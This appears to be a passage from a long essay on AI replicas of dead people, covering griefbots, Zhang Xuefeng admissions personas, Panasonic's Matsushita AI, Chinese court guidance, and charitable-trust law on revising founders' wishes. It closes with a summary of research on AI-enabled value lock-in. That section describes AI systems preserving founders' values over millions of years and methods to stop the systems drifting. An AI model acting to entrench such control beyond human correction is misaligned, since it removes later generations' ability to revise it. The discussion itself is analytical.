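Ward accepts that people reconstruct their memories even without griefbots. Imagining what a dead parent would have said can change how we remember them, and so can hearing a sister's version of an old quarrel. But she argues that griefbots add a distinctive risk. A generative bot presents what the person wrote, what the model inferred and what it invented in the same voice and on the same screen, which Ward calls boundary conflation. She compares it to reading a mostly accurate biography of an author you know well, in which some passages are invented but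 not marked as such. Because the parts you recognize are accurate, you believe the unfamiliar parts too.

She adds that people overestimate the accuracy of language models, that they trust a source more when it responds to them, and that grief can impair their thinking. People who want only a feeling of closeness are also at risk because a replica, unlike a photograph, produces new claims about what the dead person would have thought. If a man asks his dead father's replica about the news, he forms a belief about what his father would have thought, whether or not he wanted one.

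Testing a bot with questions whose answers the user already knows can make the problem worse. Suppose a bot is right 95 per cent of the time about things its users have told it, and 20 per cent of the time about everything else. If a granddaughter asks it ten questions about things she has told it, there is a 91 per cent chance that it will answer at least nine correctly, and she could reasonably conclude that it is reliable. If she then asks about something that she never knew and no other user has told it, its reply is four times as likely to be wrong as right.

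There is little direct evidence so far of how often griefbots distort memory. The woman with the photograph illustrates the risk, but her memory may not have been distorted, because she noticed that she couldn't place the scene. Someone who came to remember the scarf would be a clearer case, but might never report it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) offers some indirect evidence from simulated witness interviews, in which a chatbot's suggestive questions encouraged people to remember things that hadn't happened. The size of the effect could be quite different for mourners, who usually ask the questions and may be thinking of a scene from childhood, whereas the witnesses were answering questions about a recent event.

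Ward attributes the risk to design, so makers can reduce it. The Fredbot could not have invented the scarf, although it might have returned a sentence about some other windy day. *Remember You* suggests that designers consider how to signpost invented memories. A bot could have told the woman that it had no record of the day in the photograph and asked what she remembered. She would have missed out on a charming story, but anything she recalled would have been her own memory.

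Labels of this kind become more important as the people who knew the dead person die. The woman could at least search her own memory, but Amy Kurzweil had no memories of Fred, and by 2066 most of the grandmother's descendants may have none of her. With no memories for a replica to distort, they can get their whole idea of her from it. They will also be unable to make the kind of correction the stern man's daughter made, so they will inherit the corrections of the daughter's generation along with the original material.

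### Whether a replica should hear about the wedding

Spitale and Germani hope to avoid such problems by holding a replica to limits that the person set. They describe its proper function as "archivistic rather than generative". They expect the limits to reduce emotional over-attachment and distortion of the person's identity, and to spare relatives the uncanny sense that the dead person is doing things they would never have chosen to do. The person would authorise the replica's form and scope in advance, as with a will. Their heirs could revise, pause or retire it, and the company would act only as a custodian.

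Spitale and Germani's argument is most persuasive when a replica speaks in public. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI version of Joaquin Oliver, a student who died in the 2018 Parkland school shooting. His parents had made it as part of their campaign for gun control, and at first they used it privately to hear his voice again. Joaquin never had the chance to approve the statements that a national audience heard in his voice, though his parents may well have known what he would have thought. Under Spitale and Germani's rules, a replica would not take part in political persuasion.

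There is also a case for letting a replica learn what happens to the family. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *“AI Afterlife” as Digital Legacy*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged from their twenties to their seventies, about replicas that might represent them after death. Twelve supported letting the replica evolve and three had reservations. One man in his fifties said that his replica should understand "family updates and the evolving world around us" so that talking to it would still be worthwhile. A woman in her forties wanted meaningful conversations to continue as if she were still present. Among the three with reservations, a doctor in his thirties wanted his replica to avoid new topics that might seem inauthentic, and a professor asked what would make a changing replica the same person.

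None of the 18 had made such a replica, so they were imagining how they would feel about one. The researchers also counted several kinds of change as evolution, including changes in a replica's apparent age and way of thinking. The man who wanted family updates was asking for news rather than new values. It could be cruel to give a replica no news at all. If the grandmother's husband died in 2030, a replica that never learned of it might ask after him every time his children visited.

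Spitale and Germani's rule against simulated memories allows this. A replica could say "I hear that you got married", but "I remember your wedding" would be an invention like the scarf. The operator would keep family news in a dated file, apart from the letters, so that later readers could tell what she had known from what others had added.

But news soon leads to requests for opinions. Suppose the granddaughter marries a butcher and asks the replica whether it likes him. The grandmother's letters show that she thought killing animals was wrong. They may also show that she was fond of a neighbour who kept pigs. A frozen replica can report both facts and leave the granddaughter to draw her own conclusion. If it gives or withholds its blessing, its answer depends on the underlying model's estimate of how she would have weighed her principles against her affection. Allowing the replica to learn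 of the wedding therefore doesn't settle whether it may have a view of it.

Lei and colleagues also asked who should be able to change a replica. One woman in her fifties wanted nobody else to update hers, because other people might not understand her. A male student favoured a wider circle, saying that "a person is defined by his social connections". A businesswoman in her sixties wanted a trusted manager to review updates and reject any that her son found distasteful, because the replica would be meant to keep him company. Her wishes complicate the demand that a replica stay within limits set by the dead, because her son could remove every opinion he disliked while respecting her limits, and the replica would end up with his opinions.

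People may also want an inaccurate replica from the start. One student planned to leave out her bad temper so that her replica would get along with her family better than she had. Other participants would have excluded quarrels, sharp remarks and harm they had done to people, though a few insisted on sincerity. If the student's brother later added their old arguments from his own messages, the replica would be more like her, but he would be going against her wishes. Whether people side with him will depend on whether they value the record or see the replica as her last say about herself. A note stating that she had chosen what to leave out would be fair to both siblings, because it would keep the arguments private while making clear that the replica is not a full portrait.

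Spitale and Germani allow heirs to revise a replica but say it should not reinvent anyone, which leaves a similar question open. Correcting a wrong date or deleting a false story clearly fits both demands, but changing the grandmother's view of trout does not, unless she had said that her heirs could do so. Lei and colleagues recommend permissions that the user sets in advance, together with version control, which keeps every earlier version and a record of each edit. The granddaughter could then ask the 2026 and 2040 versions about her husband and see which edits explained the difference. She would still need to know which version the family treats as her grandmother's answer, and who decided that.

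## Zhang Xuefeng and Konosuke Matsushita: dead advisers asked new questions

Private griefbots mostly talk to people who knew the dead person. Other replicas advise strangers, who want to know what an expert would think of circumstances that arose after the expert's death. Several such replicas of Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese education consultant and influencer, appeared within weeks of his death on 24 March 2026.

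After China's national university entrance exam, the gaokao, students list the universities and subjects they want. Zhang advised families on these choices, and The World of Chinese (2026) describes his advice as frank and sometimes contentious. In 2024, advice packages associated with his service cost 11,999 and 17,999 yuan. After he died, independent developers used his books, interviews and speeches to write "skills", reusable instructions that make a general AI model answer in his manner, and some of these were free. Other developers fine-tuned models on transcripts of his broadcasts.

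Shi and DiFranzo analysed 115 posts about these personas on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and their comments. Seven discussions contained 591 of the 773 top-level comments, so the study is better evidence of which arguments people made than of how many people held each view.

One commenter expected the persona's expertise to be obsolete within "one or two years". Another pointed out that Zhang himself would have lost his value to the public if he had only repeated last year's advice. A persona fixed in March 2026 would therefore differ from him in an important way, even if it quoted him perfectly. It would also lack some of what he used to form new opinions, such as the institutional contacts and experience that one commenter said might not enter a public archive.

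The creator of one fine-tuned model suggested adding web search after a reader disputed an admission score. When someone else doubted that the model could keep up as careers changed, the creator proposed collecting other people's experiences and views, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training the model on them. Users can check an admission score against an official source, but they would have no way to tell strangers' opinions written in Zhang's voice from his own.

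### Computer science or nursing

A hypothetical student in June 2030 has a score that would get her into computer science at a distant university or nursing at one near home. Her parents run a noodle stall and could not pay for a second degree if the first did not lead to a job. She would enjoy programming more. She asks a Zhang persona which course to list first.

SourceForge's *zhangxuefeng-skill* describes a persona whose decision rules emphasise employment, income and social constraints over abstract ideals. Suppose an operator turns similar priorities into a formula, with each item marked out of 10:

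score = 0.6 × job security + 0.3 × pay + 0.1 × interest.

In 2025, computer science gets 9 for security, 9 for pay and 8 for interest, and nursing gets 8, 5 and 4. By 2030, employers hire far fewer novice programmers, so computer science falls to 4 for security and 7 for pay, while nursing rises to 9 for security. The other marks stay the same.

| Version of the persona | Computer science | Nursing | Advice |
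|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since 2025 | 8.9 | 6.7 | Computer science |
| 2030 facts, Zhang's priorities | 5.3 | 7.3 | Nursing |
| 2030 facts, new priorities (security 0.3, pay 0.2, interest 0.5) | 6.6 | 5.7 | Computer science |

The unchanged persona makes a mistake by Zhang's own standards, much as the grandmother's replica did when it refused the tank chicken. Updating its facts corrects the mistake. Changing its priorities as well might be a predicted update, if the operator has reason to think Zhang would have mellowed, or it might be the operator's own view of education. The student gets the same recommendation from the persona with changed priorities as from the unchanged one, so she can't tell from the answer whether the advice is stale or somebody has rewritten the persona's priorities.

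Updating the facts every year and leaving the priorities alone seems the most defensible policy, but it still requires judgement. "Job security" could mean having any job six months after graduation or still working in the field ten years later, and nursing might do well on one measure and badly on the other. If Zhang never specified, a living person has to choose, and the choice can look like routine data entry. Someone also has to infer the weight of each priority from an archive that probably doesn't give numbers.

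Training the persona on other people's experiences would make the two kinds of update much harder to separate. A graduate might write, "I sent two hundred applications and got one interview, but I still think people should study what they love." The first half is evidence about the job market and the second is a priority. A model trained on the whole sentence could absorb both, and the operator could not easily remove only one later.

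Advice can also change the facts it depends on if enough people follow it. Suppose the nursing course has 100 places, it admits the applicants with the highest scores, and the lowest successful score last year was 560. If a persona sends it 50 extra applicants with scores above 570, a student with 565 who followed the same advice will probably miss out. CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) reports education experts' concern that AI tools could cause a surge in similar applications. *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang Yiyi, 2026) cites a market researcher's forecast that the tools will have more than 92 million users in China in 2026. Advice that worked for a consultant's paying clients might not work when so many more applicants follow it.

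### How one family used the persona

In July 2026 a Xiaohongshu user described helping a younger sibling choose courses. The family knew little about admissions, so the user bought the current year's admissions plans and three years of past records, nearly 600 scanned pages. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, extracted details such as tuition fees and past scores. It then used an admissions skill and a Zhang-style skill to draw up lists of possible courses. One list put employment and value for money first, and another took account of the student's interests and possible further study.

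The persona mainly gave the family a way to approach the decision. Its rules of thumb included weighing tuition and the consequences of a wrong choice, looking at what happens to ordinary graduates, and working backwards from possible jobs. This process brought up subjects the family had not considered, such as supply-chain operations. The family then took into account the student's interests, academic strengths and ability to meet the physical demands of each job. They did not recommend a course for its job prospects alone, and they left the final choice to the student.

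This largely avoided attributing new opinions to Zhang. The current facts came from documents the family could inspect. When the family wanted to give employment less weight, they did so in their own discussion and didn't need to rewrite the persona. But it took a lot of work by someone who could use a coding agent, and the sibling still found discrepancies in the data. The post doesn't show that the persona improved the decision, because it didn't report where the student got in and it credited the whole process rather than the persona alone.

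Other families may get much less help. One advertisement offered parents a consultation with Zhang at home, then ended, "I only provide installation services." It targeted parents who knew little about admissions and so were least able to judge the persona's advice. Even one of the researchers, who had set up a Zhang skill for a relative, found it hard to tell whether its recommendations were sound.

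A persona can also lend authority to what the user already thinks. One commenter who had used the system said it expressed the user's inclination in Zhang's style. If the student in 2030 has already decided on computer science, hearing "Zhang" agree may stop her from looking at the employment figures.

### Consent to continued work

Some commenters defended the personas for helping families who could not afford advice. One argued that a free tool that helped more people would fit Zhang's commitments. Another asked how using a persona differed from studying his books and then advising others.

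One difference is who takes responsibility for the advice. Someone who has read Zhang's books and advises a neighbour gives their own opinion, and the neighbour can ask for their reasons or complain if the advice turns out badly. Developers could offer the same rules and records under their own names, and poor families would keep most of the benefit. If fewer people would trust the tool without Zhang's name, the name adds authority that he never gave to those particular answers.

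Other commenters objected to making him work at all. One poster contrasted Zhang's career of helping people choose with his inability to choose whether to become an AI. A commenter compared profiting from him to a "human-blood bun", a Chinese metaphor for gaining from another person's suffering. Another poster imagined a company reconstructing a former colleague from messages and documents so that the replica could keep writing code and answering people, and asked who would be responsible for the replica's mistakes. Unlike Zhang, a former colleague who is still alive could object.

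A living adviser can also turn down a task or retire. Shi and DiFranzo therefore distinguish three kinds of permission: to build a replica, to give it a particular task, and to keep it working indefinitely. Several posts warned about videos in which an AI Zhang predicted the exam's essay topics. Permission to give admissions advice would not obviously cover such predictions. One commenter joked about disconnecting the power, but switching off one computer would not remove copies of a skill that other people had downloaded.

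*Beloved Afterlives*, by Shi and DiFranzo, argues that one-time consent is not enough. The paper examines the public pages of 93 services, including memorials for people and pets and tools for imitating the living. For 82 of them, there was little information about consent or authority, or about how to object or seek redress. Some services may have better procedures that they don't publish. The search relied mainly on English-language pages, so the figures don't describe the Chinese market.

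For admissions personas, Shi and DiFranzo suggest showing the admissions year and the responsible reviewer beside each recommendation that a human has checked. A change to the model or source records would trigger another review. The student could then see that the nursing recommendation came from Zhang's priorities and 2030 employment figures, and that a named person had approved it. A separate process would let legitimate representatives ask to have the persona's tasks limited or the persona withdrawn. These measures would make it much clearer whose judgement the student was relying on, but they cost money, and free skills may have no willing reviewers.

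### Panasonic's AI version of its founder

Konosuke Matsushita, who died in 1989, founded the company now called Panasonic Holdings and was known in Japan as the "god of management". In November 2024, Panasonic announced an AI version of him based on his writings, speeches and over 3,000 voice recordings, according to Bloomberg's *Japan's God of Management Comes Back to Life as AI Model* (2024). The number of people he had trained directly was shrinking, and the company wanted to pass on his vision to the next generation. It also hoped the AI would eventually help with business decisions.

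Anyone could make a Zhang persona, but Panasonic controls the Matsushita one. It developed the system with the Matsuo Institute, a company affiliated with the University of Tokyo. The PHP Institute, which Matsushita founded, supplied books and records of his lectures. The developers describe the system in *「松下幸之助」再現AIシステムの開発* (大西, 高岸 and colleagues, 2025). They paired each of Matsushita's statements with a question it could answer. When a user asks something, the system retrieves ten relevant passages, a language model writes a reply, and a generated video shows Matsushita speaking it.

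Eight reviewers from the PHP Institute and Panasonic's history office, including people Matsushita had taught, scored the system in three rounds. The average score for historical accuracy rose from 2.70 out of 5 for the first version to 3.90 for the improved one, and the score for Matsushita's characteristic way of speaking rose from 3.06 to 4.45. The developers used these reviewers' feedback to improve the system, so the scores are not an independent test.

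The improvements also changed what the AI said Matsushita valued. When the developers asked the first version what mattered most in management, it answered "passion". The improved version answered "respect for people". Matsushita's own views could not have changed between versions, since he had been dead for over thirty years. The developers had redesigned the prompt so that the model prioritized statements about certain ideas, including respect for people. Both answers may reflect his beliefs, but the developers had to decide which ideas were central, and the new answer partly reflects their decision.

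They had also modernised his wording and removed statements that repeated the same point. This makes searching easier, but it can discard evidence of what mattered to him. A remark he made once might be as prominent as one he repeated for forty years.

大西 and colleagues wanted the system to discuss present-day problems as well as repeat past teachings, so they supplied the historical background to Matsushita's statements, such as the Depression and Japan's post-war recovery. This should make the model less likely to apply an old remark too literally, but it can't settle every new case. Suppose a manager asks whether to close a factory that is losing money. Respect for people could be a reason to keep it open, or to close it early while the company can still afford to retrain the workers. Panasonic would have an interest in the answer and would also control the prompt, the archive and the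 choice of reviewers. Trustees also have discretion over a dead donor's money, but a court can review their decisions.

Panasonic does not seem to have reported using the AI in any business decision. In a footnote to *Outside Director/UTokyo Professor × Group CTO* (2026), Panasonic describes the system as inspired by Matsushita's philosophy and writings, and says it does not intend the system "to replicate or represent" him. This aim is more modest than the developers' aim in 2025, when they wanted it to seem as if Matsushita himself were answering. It is also easier to defend, because managers can argue about what his philosophy implies without claiming to know what he would have decided. But they may find the distinction hard to remember while watching his face and listening to his voice.

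### What the Chinese court guidance leaves open

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court issued guidance to lower courts on disputes involving AI, including AI "resurrection" of the dead (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). If someone makes or uses a dead person's digital likeness without authorisation and harms that person's name, image or reputation, close relatives can sue under the Civil Code. A generative AI provider can also be liable if its service produces harmful content and the provider fails to act promptly after receiving a notice with initial evidence.

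Courts can also order people to stop before a full trial. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026) gives an official's example of someone whose face appears in AI-generated sexual rumours and who would suffer irreparable harm if the court waited.

These rules are easiest to apply to cases like the synthetic videos of the Chinese entertainer Qiao Renliang, which strangers made after his death and his family opposed. A Zhang skill is harder to classify because it may consist only of text instructions, with no face or voice, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as a digital likeness. The skill's author might also appeal to the guidance's exemption for some free open-source code. But 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) places that exemption in the part on intellectual property, so it may not protect an author whom relatives sue for using Zhang's name.

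The guidance does not specify whether attributing a new opinion to a dead person is itself a harm, or whether permission to create a replica covers later revisions. Suppose Zhang's relatives authorise a persona in 2027, and in 2030 its operator changes the priorities so that it tells poor students to follow their interests. This might contradict what Zhang had told families for years, but many people would think better of him for it, so a claim that it damaged his reputation would probably fail. No one could prove what he would have said in 2030, either.

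The court deliberately left some questions for later because there was no consensus on them. An official identified two of these in 刘's report, both about copyright. Zhang's protection depends on his close relatives, and a popular persona could easily outlast them all. If the relatives approve the new priorities, the guidance gives nobody else a clear right to object on his behalf.

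## Girard's school and Bacon's park: how courts revise a dead person's instructions

Zhang's relatives may be the only people who can object to a persona made of him. The law gives more protection to the wishes of people who leave money to charity. In a charitable trust, a founder gives property to trustees, who must use it for the public purpose the founder chose. Trustees generally need a judge's permission to depart from the founder's instructions, and the state attorney general can oppose them in court. American judges have therefore often had to decide whether to enforce or revise a dead person's values, sometimes more than a century after the death, and they have published their reasons.

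Private arrangements usually can't last that long. Under the traditional rule against perpetuities, a gift is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when it was made. The grandmother could leave money to whichever of her grandchildren reach 21, because any who do will reach that age within 21 years of the death of her last surviving child. She couldn't leave money to her great-grandchildren on the same terms, since some of their parents might be born after she died. Many American states have relaxed or abolished the rule for family trusts. Charitable trusts have long been free to continue forever, because the public benefits from them. The trustees of the retired schoolteacher's fund for poor pupils could follow his instructions indefinitely unless a court changed them.

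### Stephen Girard and the word "white"

Stephen Girard, a merchant and banker, was perhaps the richest man in America when he died in 1831. He left most of his fortune of more than $6 million in trust to the city of Philadelphia, mainly to found a boarding school for "poor male white orphan children". American Heritage's *Legacy Of Stephen Girard* describes how closely he planned the school, down to the ceiling heights and how the windows should open. He also banned clergymen from the premises so that rival doctrines would not unsettle the boys. His relatives challenged the will, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Vidal et al. v. Girard's Executors* (1844) that the school was a valid charity. It opened in 1848 as Girard College.

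In 1954 two black boys, William Foust and Robert Felder, applied and met every requirement except the racial one, but the board that ran the school for the city refused them. The city and the state took the boys' side, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1956. The boys' lawyers argued that Girard had never considered black pupils because black people were slaves when he made his will. Chief Justice Horace Stern replied that Pennsylvania had abolished slavery in 1780 and that Philadelphia was said to have had 15,000 free black residents. He saw no reason to alter the will, since the school had more qualified white applicants than it could take.

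The boys then won in the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Pennsylvania v. Board of Directors of City Trusts* (1957), the justices held that the board was a state agency, so its refusal to admit them violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. But the Philadelphia court that supervised the trust then replaced the board with thirteen private citizens, who could go on excluding black boys. Jones (1958), in *Girard College Trusteeship*, upheld the replacement, reasoning that the constitutional problem lay with the trustee, not the trust.

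The operator of a replica could do something similar. If the underlying model won't reproduce a dead man's racist opinions, the operator can switch to one that will. This might make the replica faithful to him again, or it might evade a rule that ought to apply no matter who runs the system.

Federal judges eventually decided that Pennsylvania had evaded such a rule. According to Girard College's own history, protesters gathered outside its wall every day for seven and a half months in 1965, which led to a second lawsuit. In 1968 a federal appeals court ruled that the state had again involved itself in discrimination by installing trustees who would continue it. The school admitted its first minority students that September, according to ExplorePAHistory.

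The appeals court in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Brown* also speculated about Girard's reaction, finding it inconceivable that in a changed world he would not be "quietly happy" with the result (McLaughlin, 1968). American Heritage calls this conclusion wildly improbable. Girard gave money to a school for black children during his life but left them out of his will, and during the Revolutionary War he hired men to steal slaves from Tories for him to sell. He also expected employees to follow his instructions to the letter. But he became more public-spirited as he aged, and nobody can know what his views would have been after another 137 years.

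The Fourteenth Amendment would have applied even if Girard had been certain to hate the outcome, so the ruling did not depend on the guess about what he would have wanted. Replica operators could likewise separate what a replica is allowed to do from what the person would have wanted. Suppose a family doesn't want a bigoted grandfather's replica to insult his granddaughter's husband. The operators can forbid the insults and say that they have done so. If they instead have the replica announce that it has grown fond of the man, they are inventing a change of heart.

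### A park that Macon could not keep

Augustus Bacon, a US senator from Georgia, wrote a will in 1911 that left land to the city of Macon for a whites-only park. He wrote that he felt only kindness towards black people, but that the two races should be forever separate in their social relations and should not share recreation grounds. The city eventually let black residents in. The park's managers sued to restore segregation, and in 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody could run it as a segregated park.

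Georgia's courts then had to decide whether to open the park to everyone under a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". The version they used amounts to four steps:

1. Check that the gift is charitable.
2. Ask whether carrying it out as the founder directed has become impossible or illegal.
3. Ask whether the founder had a broader charitable aim, or wanted only this particular thing.
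4. If there was a broader aim, choose the workable plan closest to it. If not, end the trust and return the property to the founder's heirs.

Bacon's gift failed at the third step. His will dedicated the park to white people in perpetuity and said that "under no circumstances" could it be put to any other use, so the Georgia judges concluded that he would rather have had no park than an integrated one. The land therefore went to his heirs. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court let this stand in *Evans v. Abney* (1970) because the state judges had applied ordinary trust law without racial motives of their own.

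Justice William Douglas, who dissented, thought that giving the land to the heirs violated Bacon's wishes at least as much. Bacon had wanted the city to have the land and had forbidden anyone to sell it. Private ownership would not keep the races apart either, since any restaurant or theatre the heirs built would have to serve black customers. A defender of the Georgia judges could answer that Bacon objected to shared recreation grounds in particular. But Bacon had stated only his first choice, and the Georgia Supreme Court itself noted that he apparently never considered what should happen if the trust failed.

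Girard's school might have met the same fate. In 1957 the Philadelphia court had found that his primary purpose was to benefit only poor white male orphans, and under Georgia's reasoning that finding could have ended the trust once the racial bar became illegal. But the federal judges in 1968 had to decide only whether the school could keep excluding black boys, and it stayed open. So the different questions before the courts may explain the different outcomes as much as any difference between the two men does. Bacon had also explained his restriction at some length, whereas Girard gave no reason for the word "white". A person who says explicitly that a value is essential, as Parfit's nobleman did, makes it harder for others to revise.

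The default rule also matters. Under a Pennsylvania statute of 2006, if a charitable purpose becomes "unlawful, impracticable or wasteful", the trust generally does not fail and the property does not go back to the heirs. The court must come as close as it can to the founder's charitable intention, whether general or specific. Bacon's park would probably have stayed open to everyone under this rule, even with the same will. People recording an archive could settle the question themselves by saying whether they would prefer an altered replica or none if theirs could no longer run as they wished.

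### Purposes and details

Judges change a founder's methods more readily than the founder's purposes. Girard had forbidden the city to sell his Pennsylvania land or to lease it for more than five years at a time. When income fell too low to run the school properly, the courts allowed some sales, and they allowed fifteen-year leases on mines because good tenants would not accept shorter ones. This kind of change is called administrative deviation. Pennsylvania judges have traditionally required both a change of circumstances that the founder did not and could not foresee and evidence that strict obedience would frustrate the founder's main objectives.

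In 2013 the city's board, by then back in charge, asked for a much larger change. The school's main fund had fallen from $333 million in 2007 to about $198 million in 2011, and the board predicted that the money would run out within 25 years. It wanted to suspend boarding and the high school and teach 425 younger children as day pupils until the fund recovered. The trial judge refused. Simpson (2016), in *Estate of S. Girard, Trust for Girard College*, upheld the decision under both doctrines. Girard had wanted to give children a home as well as lessons, so boarding was part of the gift and not a detail of management. The fund had also recovered to $262 million by 2014, so continuing was not yet impracticable. Girard had also foreseen that income would rise and fall, and his remedy was to take as many children as the income could support.

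The board's case depended on how it described Girard's purpose. Different descriptions permit different changes:

| Girard's purpose | Black boys | Girls | Day pupils only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home and school for poor white boys without fathers | No | No | No |
| A home and school for poor children who lack parental care | Yes | Yes | No |
| A school for poor children | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first description is closest to the will. The board argued for something like the third, but Simpson rejected it as too broad. In practice the school has moved to the second. The board asked to admit girls, partly to steady enrolment (Education Week, 1982). Women's groups successfully argued that Pennsylvania's equal-rights amendment required it (Education Week, 1983). The first girls arrived in 1984.

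The same choice arises for the grandmother's replica, between her stated rule about chicken and the concern behind it. An operator who described her purpose even more broadly, as being kind, could justify almost any menu.

Exceptions for details can also expand. Simpson cites the law professor Martin Begleiter, who traced how deviation grew from a narrow emergency measure in an 1862 Illinois case into a broad doctrine that courts sometimes used with little inquiry into the founder's purpose. An operator allowed to make "minor maintenance changes" to a replica without review could expand that category in the same way.

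### Buck's money and Barnes's paintings

Two well-known disputes tested how far courts would go in changing a donor's instructions. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left her estate for the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. The estate was mostly oil shares, and over the next decade its value rose from roughly $10 million to around $400 million. The foundation in charge asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, arguing that Buck would have wanted this if she had known how large the gift would become.

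In effect, the foundation asked for an idealised update, and a California court refused in 1986. Marin still had charitable needs, so spending the money there was neither illegal nor impossible, and the court did not accept that a fund may ignore its founder's limits because the money would do more good elsewhere. The word "wasteful" in newer statutes gives a foundation a better argument, though a judge could still find that grants to a rich county are not a waste. The ruling shows that cy-près is cautious, because courts won't act on a plausible guess about what a better-informed founder would have chosen until the original plan has failed.

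Albert Barnes, an art collector who died in 1951, ordered that his paintings stay exactly where they hung, in a gallery he built outside Philadelphia. His foundation ran short of money, and in 2004 a Pennsylvania judge let it move the collection to a new building in the city. The judge treated the location as an administrative detail and concluded that the foundation could not survive where it was. The paintings now hang in their old arrangement in rooms that copy the originals. Critics object that Barnes despised the city's art establishment and chose the site partly to keep away from it.

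The Barnes decision is hard to reconcile with how firm Pennsylvania's courts later were about Girard's dormitories. The evidence of financial need was stronger in the Barnes case, but the opposition may also have been weaker. Earlier in 2004, the Barnes judge had complained that the attorney general, whose job was to test the foundation's case, had simply supported it. The attorney general generally supported the Girard board too, but the trial judge in that case appointed an independent lawyer to examine the board's claims. Former pupils were also able to argue against the plan, although the judge had refused to make them a party.

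### Whether the founder should prevail

Stern defended Girard's will by arguing that owners may leave their property to anyone they like, for good or bad reasons, as long as they break no law. He quoted an earlier judge's remark that "a man's prejudices are a part of his liberty". Many charities serve only one church or one group of widows, and a founder who can't help everyone has to choose. Jones added that the right was as vital to black citizens as to white ones. Someone founding a scholarship for black students in a hostile state would not want local judges to rewrite its terms to match public opinion.

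Enforcement also protects the founder's instructions from trustees who find them inconvenient, and it encourages living people to give. Capital Research Center, which favours strict adherence to donors' wishes, praised the judge who kept Girard's boarding school open. The argument about encouraging gifts probably weakens with time, because few donors today worry about what a court will do in 150 years.

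On the other side, a dead founder can't learn from what happens, and the living bear the consequences. In *Evans v. Abney*, the majority called losing such parks part of "the price we pay for permitting deceased persons to exercise a continuing control". The living may also have paid for much of what the founder controls. Macon spent some $46,000 of public money to acquire Bacon's land, and workers on a federal employment programme cleared the undergrowth to make a park. Philadelphia managed Girard's $6 million and had increased it to more than $90 million by 1959. A defender of founders could say that the growth on a man's savings still belongs to his cause, but this is less convincing when taxpayers paid to clear the land.

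Whatever the living owe the dead, founders rely on the law for perpetual control, and the law need not grant it. One of the appeals judges observed in 1968 that when Girard made a city his trustee, he took the risk that the constitution would change. Society could also have changed the rule against perpetuities. On this view, perpetual control is a privilege with conditions that later generations may tighten.

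These arguments apply fully to a replica of the schoolteacher that decides which pupils get his money, but much less to a griefbot, because it doesn't deprive anyone of a park or a school place.

### What operators could copy from the courts

A court asks what the founder mainly wanted, lets other people dispute the answer, and gives reasons that a later court can examine. An operator who wanted to change the schoolteacher's replica could follow a similar procedure. The operator would state which of the teacher's recorded purposes the change served and why the present version defeated it. Somebody with no stake in the fund would decide, after hearing from someone assigned to argue for leaving the replica alone. If the evidence was only a forecast, the reviewer could refuse for the time being and let the operator apply again if things got worse, as the Girard judge did with the board.

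This would be far too elaborate for the grandmother's dinner menu, and it is slow even for large sums. Foust and Felder were eight and seven when they applied to Girard College, and they were adults by the time it admitted black pupils. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Girard's uncertainties persist amid disputes* (2015) reports that the judge who refused the board's plan suggested Girard's might be "the most litigated will in history". The procedure also does not guarantee a good result, since Pennsylvania's judges gave long and careful reasons for keeping the racial bar.

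*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) would rule out such revisions. It proposes an AI agent that carries out a will nobody can amend after the person's death, although the model that interprets the will may be replaced. Girard's case suggests that the will's effects could still change a great deal, because successive trustees and judges applied his unchanged instructions in very different ways. Other people could at least found schools with better rules than Girard's, which they could not do if one set of values controlled a whole society.

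When courts change how a founder's instructions are carried out, they also leave the original text intact. Girard's will still contains the word "white", and anyone can read it alongside the judgments that stopped the school from applying that restriction. The schoolteacher's replica could likewise quote his original rule to an applicant, then explain who changed it, when and why.

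## Locking in a civilisation's values: what carries over from the single person

Federal judges could overrule Girard's will because his trust had less power than the government around it. If one set of values controlled the government, no outside court could overrule those values. Some philosophers and AI researchers think advanced AI could make such control last for millions of years, partly by preserving the minds of the people who began it.

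The most detailed case is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. *AGI and Lock-in* defines global value lock-in as a situation where powerful actors could have ended up with many different values before some date, but afterwards hold only a few of these and are very unlikely to adopt any others. The three authors acknowledge as a drawback that this definition covers both a rash decision and the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries.

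### How an institution could stay faithful to its founders

An institution would first need to store its founders' values in enough detail to apply them to new cases. Writing does this poorly, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers about technologies they never imagined. A computer could instead store a whole mind, either an emulation (a working digital copy of a founder's brain) or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. Such an AI would be very close to a frozen replica. Finnveden and colleagues suggest also storing a huge amount of data about the founders, which the AI could use to work out what they would have thought.

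Stored data can decay, but comparing several copies makes it possible to correct errors. Suppose each stored digit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value for each digit, the chance of an error falls to about three in a million, and with five copies it falls to about one in a hundred million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them far apart and replace any that failed. But error correction preserves whatever is in the file, so if the makers of a founder's replica had misunderstood him, every copy would still contain their mistake a million years later.

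The institution would also need AI systems that act on the stored values, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they would. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would face an easier version of this problem than today's developers do, because human-level systems would be enough, and these could be slow and expensive if nobody else was allowed to build better ones.

Even systems that started with the right values might drift from them as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could restart the original mind whenever a hard question came up and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also present the facts to several copies in different ways and let them confer, or have less-informed copies check the conclusions of better-informed ones. Finnveden and colleagues note that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human.

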